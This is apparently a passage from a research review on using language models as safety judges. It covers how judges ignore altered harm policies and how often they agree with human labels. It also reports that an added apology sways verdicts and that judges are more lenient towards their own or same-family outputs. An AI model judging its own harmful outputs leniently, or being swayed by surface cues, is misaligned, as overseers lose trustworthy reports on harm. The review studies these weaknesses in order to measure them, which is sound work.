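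First, the researchers removed the policy from the instructions. The judges' accuracy hardly changed, which suggests they had been applying standards from their training that happened to resemble the policy. A high score on an ordinary safety test may therefore be weak evidence that a judge reads its policy.

They then supplied two altered policies. One classified every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other was stricter throughout and classified even a request for information about self-harm support as unsafe. To follow these policies, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed about 5% on average, and their accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points. The 5% may overstate how far the judges adapted, because it includes any verdicts that changed for the wrong reason.

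This complicates the idea that safety training simply makes a judge strict. When the instructions asked for a much lower threshold, the judges mostly failed to lower it. They also failed to relax enough when the policy declared a topic safe. Their thresholds seem to have been hard to move in either direction by stating a new policy. Small changes in wording can still have large effects, as they did on the harmful-response rates that Claude Sonnet 4.6 measured, but a user cannot rely on them to make a judge apply the intended policy.

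To test whether the judges had simply misunderstood the altered policies, Alloula and colleagues gave the same definitions without mentioning safety and asked for "class 1" or "class 2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe". The judges then adapted more than twice as well, but still not fully. They could therefore understand much of the policy, and the word "unsafe" itself seems to have made them apply a different standard despite the instructions.

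An absurd policy, under which only ball sports were unsafe, gave a similar result. Most judges followed it perfectly on harmless text about sports and other subjects. But on harmful content unrelated to sport, the Claude models and Cohere's small Tiny Aya got 15% to 45% of the items wrong. Llama Guard and Nemotron, two of the fine-tuned safety models, also did badly.

The judges used new facts about a text better than new rules for labelling it. In another test, the prompts contained slang or referred to events from after July 2024, which many of the models had not seen in training. Adding a short explanation raised the average F1 by 0.06, while an irrelevant explanation had little negative effect.

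Alloula and colleagues suggest that safety training causes this rigidity by teaching models a fixed meaning of "unsafe". The results with neutral class names support that explanation, but the study did not compare any model before and after safety training. The rigidity can also be useful, since a judge that follows any policy is easier to mislead with a bad one. The judges that adapted best to new policies were not consistently more accurate under the ordinary one, so a judge can agree closely with human labels and still ignore much of what its user tells it to count as harm.

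## How well do model judges agree with people about harm, and what predicts it?

In published studies, model judges agree with people about harm from about 50% to almost 99% of the time. Much of this range comes from which responses the judges rate and how each study defines harm, since the same judge can do very well in one study and badly in another. Larger judges often agree with people somewhat more, and judges tend to do better when the criteria are explicit. None of the studies tested whether a judge's own harmlessness affects how often it agrees with people.

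### Choosing the safer of two responses

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared 11 general chat models as judges on 2,303 pairs of responses. Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts, and five older models answered them. For each pair, a judge read a short instruction, two worked examples and the two responses, then answered A, B or tie. Every judge saw each pair in both orders. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human verdict, with the number of pairs in brackets.

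| Judge | All pairs | Child sexual abuse (1,152) | Sexually explicit (484) | Toxicity (428) | Misinformation (131) | Self-harm (108) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 71 | 78 | 59 | 69 | 60 | 59 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 70 | 76 | 61 | 70 | 61 | 58 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69 | 75 | 63 | 68 | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-4o | 68 | 73 | 60 | 67 | 59 | 56 |
| Mistral Large | 68 | 69 | 73 | 65 | 60 | 55 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67 | 71 | 61 | 65 | 59 | 58 |
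| Claude 3 Haiku | 66 | 72 | 56 | 66 | 58 | 56 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66 | 73 | 54 | 66 | 54 | 54 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65 | 70 | 59 | 65 | 57 | 54 |
| Command R Plus | 62 | 66 | 55 | 64 | 50 | 47 |
| Command R | 62 | 69 | 47 | 64 | 58 | 52 |

A judge that picked A or B at random would match the human verdict at most half the time, so several of the figures for self-harm and misinformation are barely better than guessing. The self-harm figures could also be off by about nine percentage points either way, because they are based on only 108 pairs. The overall figures are higher because half the pairs concern child sexual abuse, where most judges did best. If all five categories counted equally, Llama 3 70B's agreement would fall from 71% to 65%.

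The judges and annotators had different instructions, which may have lowered these figures. The judges had to answer "tie" when two responses were equally safe, but Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant encouraged the annotators to choose the better-quality response in that case. Even a judge that followed its instructions perfectly would therefore have disagreed with the annotators on some pairs. Unlike the judges, the annotators had also received detailed training on what counts as unsafe.

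Disagreement among people explains less of the gap, at least for child sexual abuse. The two specialists who labelled each pair in this category agreed with each other 97% of the time, while the best model judge agreed with them 78% of the time. The number of specialists comes from the paper's appendix; the body of the paper describes three human verdicts per pair.

### What an apology does to a verdict

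A judge can agree with people while relying on the wrong cues, such as the apologies that may have helped some judges in SG-Bench. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested for this by adding an apology to responses and leaving the rest unchanged. In one example, a user asks for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. The altered response opens with an apology and a refusal, then gives the same tweets as the original.

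They used the altered responses in two ways. First, each judge compared a response with a copy that had the apology added, for which the right verdict is a tie. The table shows how much more often the judge preferred the copy to the original, in percentage points. Second, in a test closer to normal use, judges compared responses from two different models. The researchers added the apology to all of one model's responses and measured the change in how often that model won.

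| Judge | Net preference for the apologetic copy | Change in the apologetic model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 | +12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +40 | +5 |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

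The effect was much smaller when the responses also differed in other ways, presumably because the judges had more information to use. Still, a shift of 15 points could easily reverse a comparison between two models.

Judges that agreed more with people were no better at ignoring the apology. Across the 11 judges, the rank correlation between overall agreement and the size of the apology's effect was about 0.3 in the first test and 0.1 in the second, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Command R Plus was almost unaffected by apologies but tied for the lowest agreement with people. A researcher who checked only agreement with people would have chosen GPT-4o mini instead, although apologies strongly affected its judgments.

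### Responses that another judge had already flagged

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues report the most pessimistic results in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). They sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open models, both in plain form and with four kinds of attack. People then labelled 6,642 of the responses from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful.

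Four fine-tuned classifiers, including HarmBench's own and Llama Guard 3, judged the same responses. For the main comparison, the researchers balanced the data so that half the responses from each combination of model and attack were harmful. Guessing would therefore give 50% accuracy. The classifiers averaged 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to one of its captions.

Accuracy also depended on which model had written the response. For plain requests, HarmBench's classifier correctly judged about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58% of Gemma 3 27B's. Plain requests produced some of the hardest responses to judge from Llama, but not from Gemma, so how hard an attack made judging depended on the model. Accuracy varied by type of harm and by individual request too. The classifiers averaged 70% accuracy on the 41 requests where they were most accurate, but that figure is inflated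 because the researchers selected the requests by accuracy.

Changing the threshold of the classifier JailJudge would not have helped much on Llama's responses, because it was poor at telling harmful responses from harmless ones. Its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, where 0.5 is guessing.

These results come from a sample with few easy cases, so they don't show that safety judges usually do no better than a coin flip. To save effort, Schwinn and colleagues had people label only responses that another classifier, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. By the published counts, people considered only 1,437 of these 6,642 responses (22%) harmful, although the paper's text swaps the harmful and harmless percentages. The sample therefore left out nearly all plain refusals, which are the easiest responses to judge, and included many responses that StrongREJECT had misjudged.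 It also can't be used to measure how much harm the classifiers would miss among responses that StrongREJECT did not flag.

A judge that correctly passes 900 plain refusals but is right about only 55% of 100 difficult responses is still 95.5% accurate overall. This may be why HarmBench's classifier did so badly here but reached 97.4% accuracy in the study by Wan and colleagues, where only 48 of 1,040 responses were harmful.

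The human labellers counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not work. HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard apply other standards, so some of their apparent errors may be disagreements about what counts as harm. The study also did not test any frontier chat models as judges.

Difficult responses matter most, however, to researchers who test attacks. Some attacks try thousands of small variations on a request and count as successful if the judge flags any response, so the judge has thousands of chances to raise a false alarm. In one comparison, this kind of attack appeared to have the highest success rate, but it had the lowest once the researchers accounted for false alarms.

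### Why other studies report much higher agreement

Several studies from 2026 report much better results. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had two researchers label 200 answers to harmful requests and compared four judges' verdicts with those labels. In *Chain of Risk*, by Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), three people and two judges scored 80 samples of models' reasoning and final answers for 20 kinds of harm. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, people checked 90 responses for violations of specific rules. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts labelled counselling responses as harmful or not.

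| Study and judge | What they judged | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | Answers to harmful requests | 93% | 0.86 (calculated) |
| Kumar and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 | The same answers | 91% | about 0.8 (calculated) |
| Kumar and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 | The same answers | 82% | 0.62–0.65 (calculated) |
| Li and colleagues, two judges | Final answers, for 20 kinds of harm | – | 0.74 |
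| *EUDAIMONIA* | Violations of specific rules | 87% | 0.71 |
| *MHSafeEval* | Counselling responses | 78–87% | 0.33–0.39 |
| *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS*, GPT-4o | Answers in Arabic | about 50% | about 0 (calculated) |

How researchers select the answers can make a judge look better or worse, and a balanced sample can hide a large amount of missed harm. Kumar and colleagues chose 100 answers that GPT-4o mini had labelled unsafe and 100 that it had labelled safe. People disagreed with 1 of the unsafe labels and 13 of the safe ones, so the judge caught 88% of the harmful answers in the sample. If it flagged only 10% of a model's answers, and each kind of label was right as often as before, it would be right about 88% of all answers but catch only 46% of the harmful ones, because 13% of a much larger share of answers would be wrongly labelled safe. This is only an illustration,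 since the error rate would probably be lower for a very safe model.

Base rates explain why agreement was high but kappa was low in *MHSafeEval*. The judge flagged between 91.5% and 95.2% of the harmful responses. Combined with the agreement and kappa, this implies that at least 70% of the responses were harmful and that the judge passed fewer than four in ten of the harmless ones. When most responses are harmful, flagging nearly everything produces high agreement but low kappa, because kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance.

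In the Arabic study, GPT-4o was lenient and also barely distinguished unsafe answers from safe ones. It flagged only 22% of the unsafe answers. Because about half of all the answers were unsafe, its accuracy of 50% means that it also flagged about 22% of the safe ones. Its sensitivity (d′) was therefore close to zero, and always answering "safe" would have been about as accurate.

The kappa of 0.74 that Li and colleagues report may make judging harm look easier than it is. Each answer received 20 scores, including ones for piracy and environmental damage. People and judges can easily agree that bomb-making instructions don't involve piracy, so part of the agreement is about which kind of harm an answer involves rather than whether it is harmful enough to count as unsafe.

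### Disguised requests in Chinese

Seven fine-tuned classifiers did poorly on C-SafeQA, the Chinese test from Yang and colleagues' *Who Judges the Judges?*. The table shows the classifiers' results on 35,508 responses to disguised requests, excluding those with a disputed reference label. Qwen3Guard could also answer "disputed", so it appears twice, with those answers counted first as safe and then as unsafe. d′ and c are calculated from the published rates.

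| Classifier | Unsafe responses flagged | Safe responses flagged | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 82.7% | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3Guard, disputed as safe | 45.4% | 6.8% | 83.6% | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3Guard, disputed as unsafe | 60.2% | 14.9% | 80.1% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% | 83.1% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 82.1% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
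| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 82.1% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% | 80.7% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 33.6% | −0.7 | −0.2 |

Calling every response safe would have been 79.9% accurate, so an accuracy above 80% is not necessarily good. The classifiers differ much more in recall than in accuracy, and much of the difference in recall comes from their thresholds. WildGuard caught about a third as many unsafe responses as YuFeng-XGuard, although its sensitivity (d′) was only 0.4 lower. Counting Qwen3Guard's disputed answers as unsafe raised its recall by 15 percentage points but left its d′ about the same. PolyGuard flagged safe responses more often than unsafe ones, which is a separate problem from the threshold.

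The classifiers' accuracy depended heavily on the type of disguise. For two disguises that hide a message in the layout of the text, no classifier caught more than about a quarter of the unsafe responses. Some classifiers also seemed to judge the task rather than its result. In one case, a model translated a French sentence that praised smoking and dismissed its dangers. The reference label was unsafe because the translation repeated the message without a warning, but YuFeng-XGuard labeled it safe. A different policy might reasonably allow that translation, so the case also shows how much agreement depends on the definition of harm.

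The classifiers disagreed with the reference labels much less often on plain requests than on disguised ones. This comparison exaggerates the effect of disguise, because only 39 of the 2,152 responses to plain requests were unsafe. A classifier that flagged nothing would have disagreed with fewer than 2% of the labels for plain requests and about 20% of those for disguised requests.

C-SafeQA also measures agreement with people only indirectly. Three frontier models proposed each label, and a fourth, Claude Opus 4.8, reviewed the cases where they disagreed. Experts then checked 20% of the unanimous cases, 40% of those split two to one and 80% of those where all three models differed. If the frontier models made the same mistake, it could remain in the labels, and a classifier that judged the case correctly would then be marked wrong.

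### When people disagree with each other

People don't always agree about harm, which limits how well any judge can agree with them. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the turns. On those turns, a judge giving yes-or-no verdicts matched the human label 93% of the time, and judges did worse on turns that divided people more. The study was about general conversation, but if the same pattern holds for harm, obvious cases would be easier to judge than borderline ones.

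Researchers often treat the agreement between two people as the most that a judge could achieve. In *EUDAIMONIA*, for example, two people agreed on 88.9% of cases, with a kappa of 0.76, and the judge agreed with a person on 86.7%. But the judge could in principle have agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other. Suppose every response has a correct label and each person independently gives it with probability r. Two people then agree with probability

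a = r² + (1 − r)²

because they agree when both are right and when both are wrong. If a is 0.889, r is about 0.94. A perfect judge would therefore agree with any one person 94% of the time, and the observed 86.7% corresponds to a judge that is right about 92% of the time. The calculation fails if people tend to make the same mistakes, or if a borderline case has no correct label.

This helps explain why the judges in Li and colleagues agreed with people slightly better than people agreed with each other. For final answers, the average kappa was 0.74 between a judge and a person and 0.68 between two people. Scoring 20 kinds of harm for every sample is tedious, so some of the human disagreement may have been carelessness rather than a real difference of opinion.

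Human errors affect some labels. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared three people with three frontier models that read the same detailed definitions of harmful intent. The models were unanimous more often than the people were. The researchers examined all 91 cases in which most of the people disagreed with most of the models, and found that annotators had systematically misapplied the instructions. For example, when a conversation fitted several categories, they often chose only one. But agreement among models does not prove that they are right. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their four classifiers agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong according to the human labels.

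### What predicts agreement?

How much judges agree clearly depends on the subject and the criterion. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had six judges assess the same responses and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. On whether a response was safe, alpha was between 0.42 and 0.61 for requests about violence and crime, depending on the language, but slightly below zero for regulated advice and automated decisions. The judges still gave the same verdict in 74% to 79% of comparisons in the second group, because "safe" was by far the most common answer. Much of the disagreement there probably came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of those responses unsafe. The study had no human labels, so we cannot tell whether Haiku or the other judges were right, but judges who disagreed this much could not all have agreed closely with the same person.

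The judges agreed much better on whether a response to a request about violence was a refusal, with an alpha of around 0.9. Comparisons between judges and people show a similar difference between explicit and interpretive criteria. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of refusals that draw on psychology, judges agreed well with people on whether a response refused and whether it pointed to outside help. They agreed less on whether it was psychologically sound, and the chosen judge rated this more generously than either annotator did.

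Clearer criteria may therefore help. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking judges specific questions, such as whether a response contains misinformation. But when Alloula and colleagues removed the policy from their judges' instructions, accuracy hardly changed.

Language seems to matter less than the Arabic result suggests. Zhou and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a human annotator on whether responses gave harmful help. Kappa was 0.92 in English, 0.82 in Chinese and 0.81 in text that mixed languages, but the last two groups had only 55 responses each, so their lower agreement could be due to chance. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that judges agreed with each other about violence as well in Arabic as in English (alpha was 0.60 in both), but less well in Hindi (0.48) and Telugu (0.42). The non-English responses were translations from English, and judges can agree with each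 other while making the same mistakes.

GPT-4o's failure in Arabic probably had other causes besides language. About a quarter of the prompts in *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* concerned Islamic or Arab culture, including religious accuracy and local customs, where a general-purpose judge may apply different standards. The human scale also had a "slightly unsafe" category for responses with subtle bias but no direct harm. The testers kept the prompts that worked best against the models, which would have made the answers harder to judge than usual. The study tested only one judge and had no English version of the test, so it cannot separate these explanations.

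Judge size has a modest and inconsistent effect. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant state in their main text that smaller models always agreed less with people than larger ones from the same family, but in the appendix they make exceptions for the GPT-4 and Command R families, which their published figures support. The larger model did better by three to five percentage points in the Llama, Claude and Mistral families, the two Command R models tied, and GPT-4o mini narrowly beat both GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. The one-point gap between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o could easily be due to chance. Size made a much bigger difference to OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards graders, but the smallest of those used a tiny fraction of the largest one's computing power.

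None of these studies tested whether general capability predicts agreement with people about harm, but their results suggest that a newer, stronger model is not always the better choice. In the comparison by Kumar and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with people less than GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and even the older classifier Llama Guard 2 did. Llama Guard 2 scored 84.5%. But Sonnet 5 was the best of three judges in *CompanionSafe*, with a kappa of 0.95. The two studies used different material and instructions, so Sonnet 5 may have applied a standard that suited one set of labels better than the other.

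These studies allow only a rough comparison between a judge's own harmlessness and its agreement with people. Three of the judges in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also appear in SG-Bench, though perhaps in slightly different versions. In SG-Bench, Claude 3 Haiku resisted jailbreaks best of the three, followed by Llama 3 8B and then GPT-4 Turbo. Their agreement with people on which response was safer was almost identical, at 66%, 66% and 67%. Three models are far too few to rule out a relationship, and the mismatched instructions about ties may have hidden real differences between them.

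## Do models go easy on their own outputs?

Many judge models favour their own answers even when those answers are worse, although researchers disagree about how much of this is because the judge wrote them. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, programming and reading tests, which have correct answers to check against. There is much less evidence on judgements of harm. In one child-safety benchmark, judges were modestly more lenient towards models from their own family.

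### Deserved and undeserved preference

A good model may rightly rate its own answers highly. Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of problems and its rival solves 50%. A perfect judge would favour the first model in most comparisons with a clear winner, so that model could usually pick its own answers without being biased. A judge shows self-preference only when it gives its own output more credit than the output deserves.

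Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated the two by using questions with checkable answers in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie. For the comparisons in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, the researchers calculated

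harmful self-preference propensity = (times the judge picked its own wrong answer) / (all such comparisons)

Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tests. They also picked their own answers more often, and these choices were mostly justified. When only one of two answers to a math problem was right and Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own, its answer was the right one about 97% of the time.

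But when only the other model's answer was right, Qwen still picked its own in 86% of the mathematics comparisons and 73% of the general knowledge ones. The 97% and the 86% are compatible because Qwen seldom got a problem wrong that the other model got right. A judge that guessed each time would pick its own answer in both orders only about a quarter of the time. Stronger models were generally more likely to pick their own answer when only the other model's was right, although the trend was weaker for programming.

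Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found a similar pattern in reading comprehension. DeepSeek-V3 judged itself the winner in 73% of its comparisons with other models, but it won only 66% when scored against the correct answers. Weaker models underestimated themselves.

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked for pairs of equally good answers. Two separate models gave answers from 20 models scores out of ten, and the researchers paired answers whose scores differed by no more than 0.25. They measured how much more often each judge picked its own answer than expected from a baseline that excluded its answers. More capable models often had no less self-preference than others, and sometimes more. However, the paired answers were only roughly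 equal in quality. When three experts grouped difficult examples by quality, their groups matched the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs.

### Comparing a judge's leniency towards itself and others

A lenient judge approves many of its own failures, but it also approves many of everyone else's. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, therefore compared the two. They studied judges that answer yes or no to separate criteria, such as whether a program passes a particular test. Their ratio considers only criteria that an output failed:

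ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A judge that wrongly passes 12% of its own failures and 8% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Models from the judge's own family don't count as unrelated and get a separate ratio. The table gives both ratios for six of the twelve judges.

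| Judge | Code, itself | Code, its family | Medical chat, itself | Medical chat, its family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 11.91 | 1.54 | 1.37 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 5.97 | 8.95 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.62 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.54 | 1.27 | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 1.20 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 1.18 | 1.12 | 1.06 |

The medical figures are less certain because the medical criteria couldn't be checked automatically, as code can by running tests. Pombal and colleagues instead used a majority vote of five models as the correct verdict.

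GPT-5's ratio of 20 also makes the effect look larger than it is. GPT-5 judged 97% of the code criteria correctly, so it wrongly passed very few failures by unrelated models, and dividing by such a small number gives a large ratio. GPT-5 also writes good code, so its remaining bugs may be hard for any judge to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only outputs of similar difficulty, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three groups and zero in the easiest one, so difficulty explained only part of the effect. On medical criteria that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had both failed, GPT-5 was still 1.46 times as likely to pass itself.

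In the medical test, GPT-5 scored its own answers about four points out of 100 higher than its general leniency would predict. Judges were especially lenient towards their own answers on criteria that describe something an answer should not do, and on criteria about referring people to emergency care. This could matter for judging harm, because safety criteria are often of the first kind.

Rankings and raw scores can also give opposite impressions of the same judge, because a strict judge can give every answer a low score and still rank its own first. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. One of them, a GPT model called Terra, ranked its own answer above 93.7% of its competitors. But in raw scores on a five-point scale, Terra appeared to underrate that answer by 0.75 points.

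### How much is just difficulty?

Questions that a model gets wrong tend to be hard for it, and a judge may choose badly on hard questions whoever wrote the answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this with a control group. Wherever the judge's own answer was the worse one, they replaced it with a similarly inferior answer from another model and asked the judge to compare that with the same better answer. They then calculated

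Δ = P(judge votes for its own worse answer) − P(judge votes for the other model's worse answer)

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies in this way, using 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6% of the self-preference that the original method measured also appeared in the control group. They attribute this share to the judges' uncertainty. In half of the experiments, the remaining effect was not statistically significant. The table gives some of the results, in percent. The middle column of figures is the first minus the last.

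| Judge and test | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer (implied) | Difference, Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, general knowledge | 62.0 | 42.7 | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 35.5 | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 21.4 | 25.2 | −3.8 |
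| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 |

The average of about 90% is no reassurance to anyone who uses a strong model as a judge, because on general knowledge about a third of the original effect remained for the two largest models in the table. Results such as GPT-4's, where the judge was harder on itself than on others, also raise the average. Individual figures can be unreliable when they are based on few answers. For example, Qwen2.5 72B had only 20 wrong answers in mathematics.

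The control group may also remove more than the effect of uncertainty. A judge that wrongly treats Sydney as the capital of Australia will favour any answer that says so, whoever wrote it. The control group would remove this preference too, even though it comes from a confident mistake rather than a guess. Roytburg and colleagues found that judges were about as uncertain when voting on their own answers as on other models' answers. That makes authorship a less likely cause, but it does not separate guesses from confident mistakes.

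A judge that repeats the mistakes it made when answering will approve too many of its own bad answers, even if it can't tell which answers are its own.

### Recognition, familiarity and shared belief

Judges might also favour their own answers because they recognise them. Mahbub and Feng had five models choose the better of two answers, and separately asked them which one they had written. When a model's own answer was wrong, recognising it correlated with preferring it (0.63).

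The researchers then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Judges became worse at recognising their own answers and less likely to prefer them when they were wrong. The same edits had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, so the edits probably worked by hiding authorship rather than by making the answers worse. This supports recognition as a cause of the preference better than the correlation does.

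In the next experiment, each judge rewrote the other model's answer in its own words, so that both answers had the judge's style. Self-preference and recognition both increased, whereas self-preference should have disappeared if style were its only cause. Mahbub and Feng conclude that when style no longer distinguishes the answers, a judge favours the one it agrees with, which they call "shared belief".

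Shared belief could also explain the correlation of 0.63. If a judge assumes that it wrote the answer it agrees with, agreement could produce both the recognition and the preference. Pombal and colleagues' results are ambiguous in the same way. In their code test, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for judges' own outputs that they identified as theirs and 0.72 for those they did not. The harmful models that Weckauff and colleagues trained made similar errors on each other's answers and on their own, which fits shared belief better than recognition.

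Judges may also favour their own outputs because the wording is familiar. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Wataoka and colleagues had attributed self-preference to low perplexity, meaning that judges favour text they find predictable. A model usually finds its own text predictable, but it also finds some text by others predictable. Pombal and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing outputs that were about equally predictable to the judge. Among the most predictable quarter, the self-preference ratio was still 1.48 for code, so familiarity cannot fully explain the preference there. The ratio was 1.03 for medical chat, but the nine judges in this analysis had already shown little self-preference on that test.

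### Leniency in judging harm

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to 500 prompts that pose risks to children. Some prompts took the point of view of a child becoming dependent on a chatbot, others that of an adult who wants help gaining a child's trust. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 graded the responses from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severe harm). A weighted average of 1.7 or more counted as unacceptable.

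Since all three judges had also answered the prompts, Krishna-Kumar and colleagues checked for self-preference. They first compared the failure rates that each judge gave to each model and saw no strong pattern. But raw rates can hide leniency, because some judges are stricter than others and some models give worse answers. They therefore fitted a logistic regression to 7,489 individual verdicts:

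log-odds of flagging = α + β × (same family) + (effect of the answering model) + (effect of the judge)

The last two terms account for differences in the models' safety and the judges' strictness, so β measures whether a judge is more or less likely to flag responses from its own family. The estimate was −0.350 and highly statistically significant. The odds of flagging a response were about 30% lower when the judge and the answering model came from the same family. For example, a response with a 30% chance of being flagged by an unrelated judge would have about a 23% chance with a related one.

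The effect was modest and did not change the main ranking of the models. Claude Opus 4.6 supplied 70% of the panel's score and was itself among the safest models, which could suggest bias toward its own outputs, but its failure rate was still relatively low when the researchers removed it from the panel.

Because the regression contains no human labels, it shows that related judges were more lenient than unrelated ones, but not which judges were right. It also estimates one average effect for three families, so one family could account for much of it. A stronger test would use human labels, like the 1,021 that Krishna-Kumar and colleagues had for other purposes, to check whether each judge misses harmful responses from its own family more often than those from other families.

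*MHSafeEval*, the study of mental-health counselling, reports no sign of self-preference, but its test was much weaker. GPT-4o mini judged whether each turn by a simulated counsellor was harmful, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite then judged the same turns. The researchers reasoned that self-preference would make the two judges agree more often on turns by OpenAI models, but the judges agreed on 60.3% of turns by GPT-3.5 and 61.9% of turns by Gemini 2.5.

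However, self-preference could lower agreement between the judges rather than raise it. If GPT-4o mini excused harmful turns by GPT-3.5 and Gemini did not, the two judges would agree less on GPT-3.5. They would also agree less on Gemini 2.5 if Gemini were lenient towards its own family. If both judges were equally lenient towards their own families, the two agreement rates could be almost the same, as they were.

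Agreement also doesn't show which judge is more lenient. If two judges disagree on 40 of 100 turns, one may have flagged all 40, or each may have flagged 20 that the other passed. *MHSafeEval* therefore does not contradict the finding of *CAREBench*, which used three judges and measured the direction of their disagreements.

The low agreement is a more serious problem for *MHSafeEval* than self-preference. For Llama 3.1, the two judges agreed on only 40.6% of turns, so many verdicts depended on which judge gave them.

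### What a very safe model might miss

A model's leniency towards its own outputs is separate from its harmlessness. A very safe model produces few harmful answers, so it has few to judge leniently, but those few may be the ones it is least able to recognise as harmful. Similarly, Qwen2.5 72B seldom made mistakes in mathematics but usually favoured its own answers when they were wrong.

This could distort a comparison between models. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 2% of model A's answers are harmful and 20% of model B's are. If A flags half of its own harmful answers, B flags 80% of its own, and neither flags harmless answers, the measured rates would be 1% for A and 16% for B. A's rate is off by 1 percentage point and B's by 4, but B's measured rate is sixteen times A's, while its true rate is only ten times A's.

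Whether safer models have this problem depends on whether they give harmful answers because they miss the harm or because they notice it and comply anyway. In a rough comparison based on the *SDGO* results for disguised requests, Llama 3.1 8B failed to recognise the harm in about 38% of the requests it answered harmfully, compared with about 23% for the much less safe Qwen2.5 7B.

Two models are too few to establish a general rule, and the verdicts were on requests rather than finished answers. In the study of performance targets, agents that judged their own bad runs showed no clear pattern of leniency or harshness.

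Another difficulty appears in *CAREBench*, where Claude Fable 5 was the safest model. Only 2.3% of its responses were unacceptable, and most of these involved emotional support rather than help for predators. In one case, a user mentioned suicidal thoughts at three in the morning and called the chatbot their only support. Fable 5 recognised the crisis but then gave a long guide to coping. Its unacceptable responses averaged a score of 2.21 and none reached 4, while Grok 4.1's averaged 3.96.

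With a cutoff of 1.7, a judge that scored everything half a point lower would clear many of Fable 5's failures but few of Grok's. The same leniency can therefore remove a larger share of a safe model's failures, because they are closer to the cutoff. That closeness would also make a safe model appear to overlook its own failures when any judge would find them hard to classify. A fair test would need to compare the judge's verdicts on its own harmful answers with its verdicts on equally subtle ones by other models, a control like the one Roytburg and colleagues used.

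### Do other models make the same mistakes?

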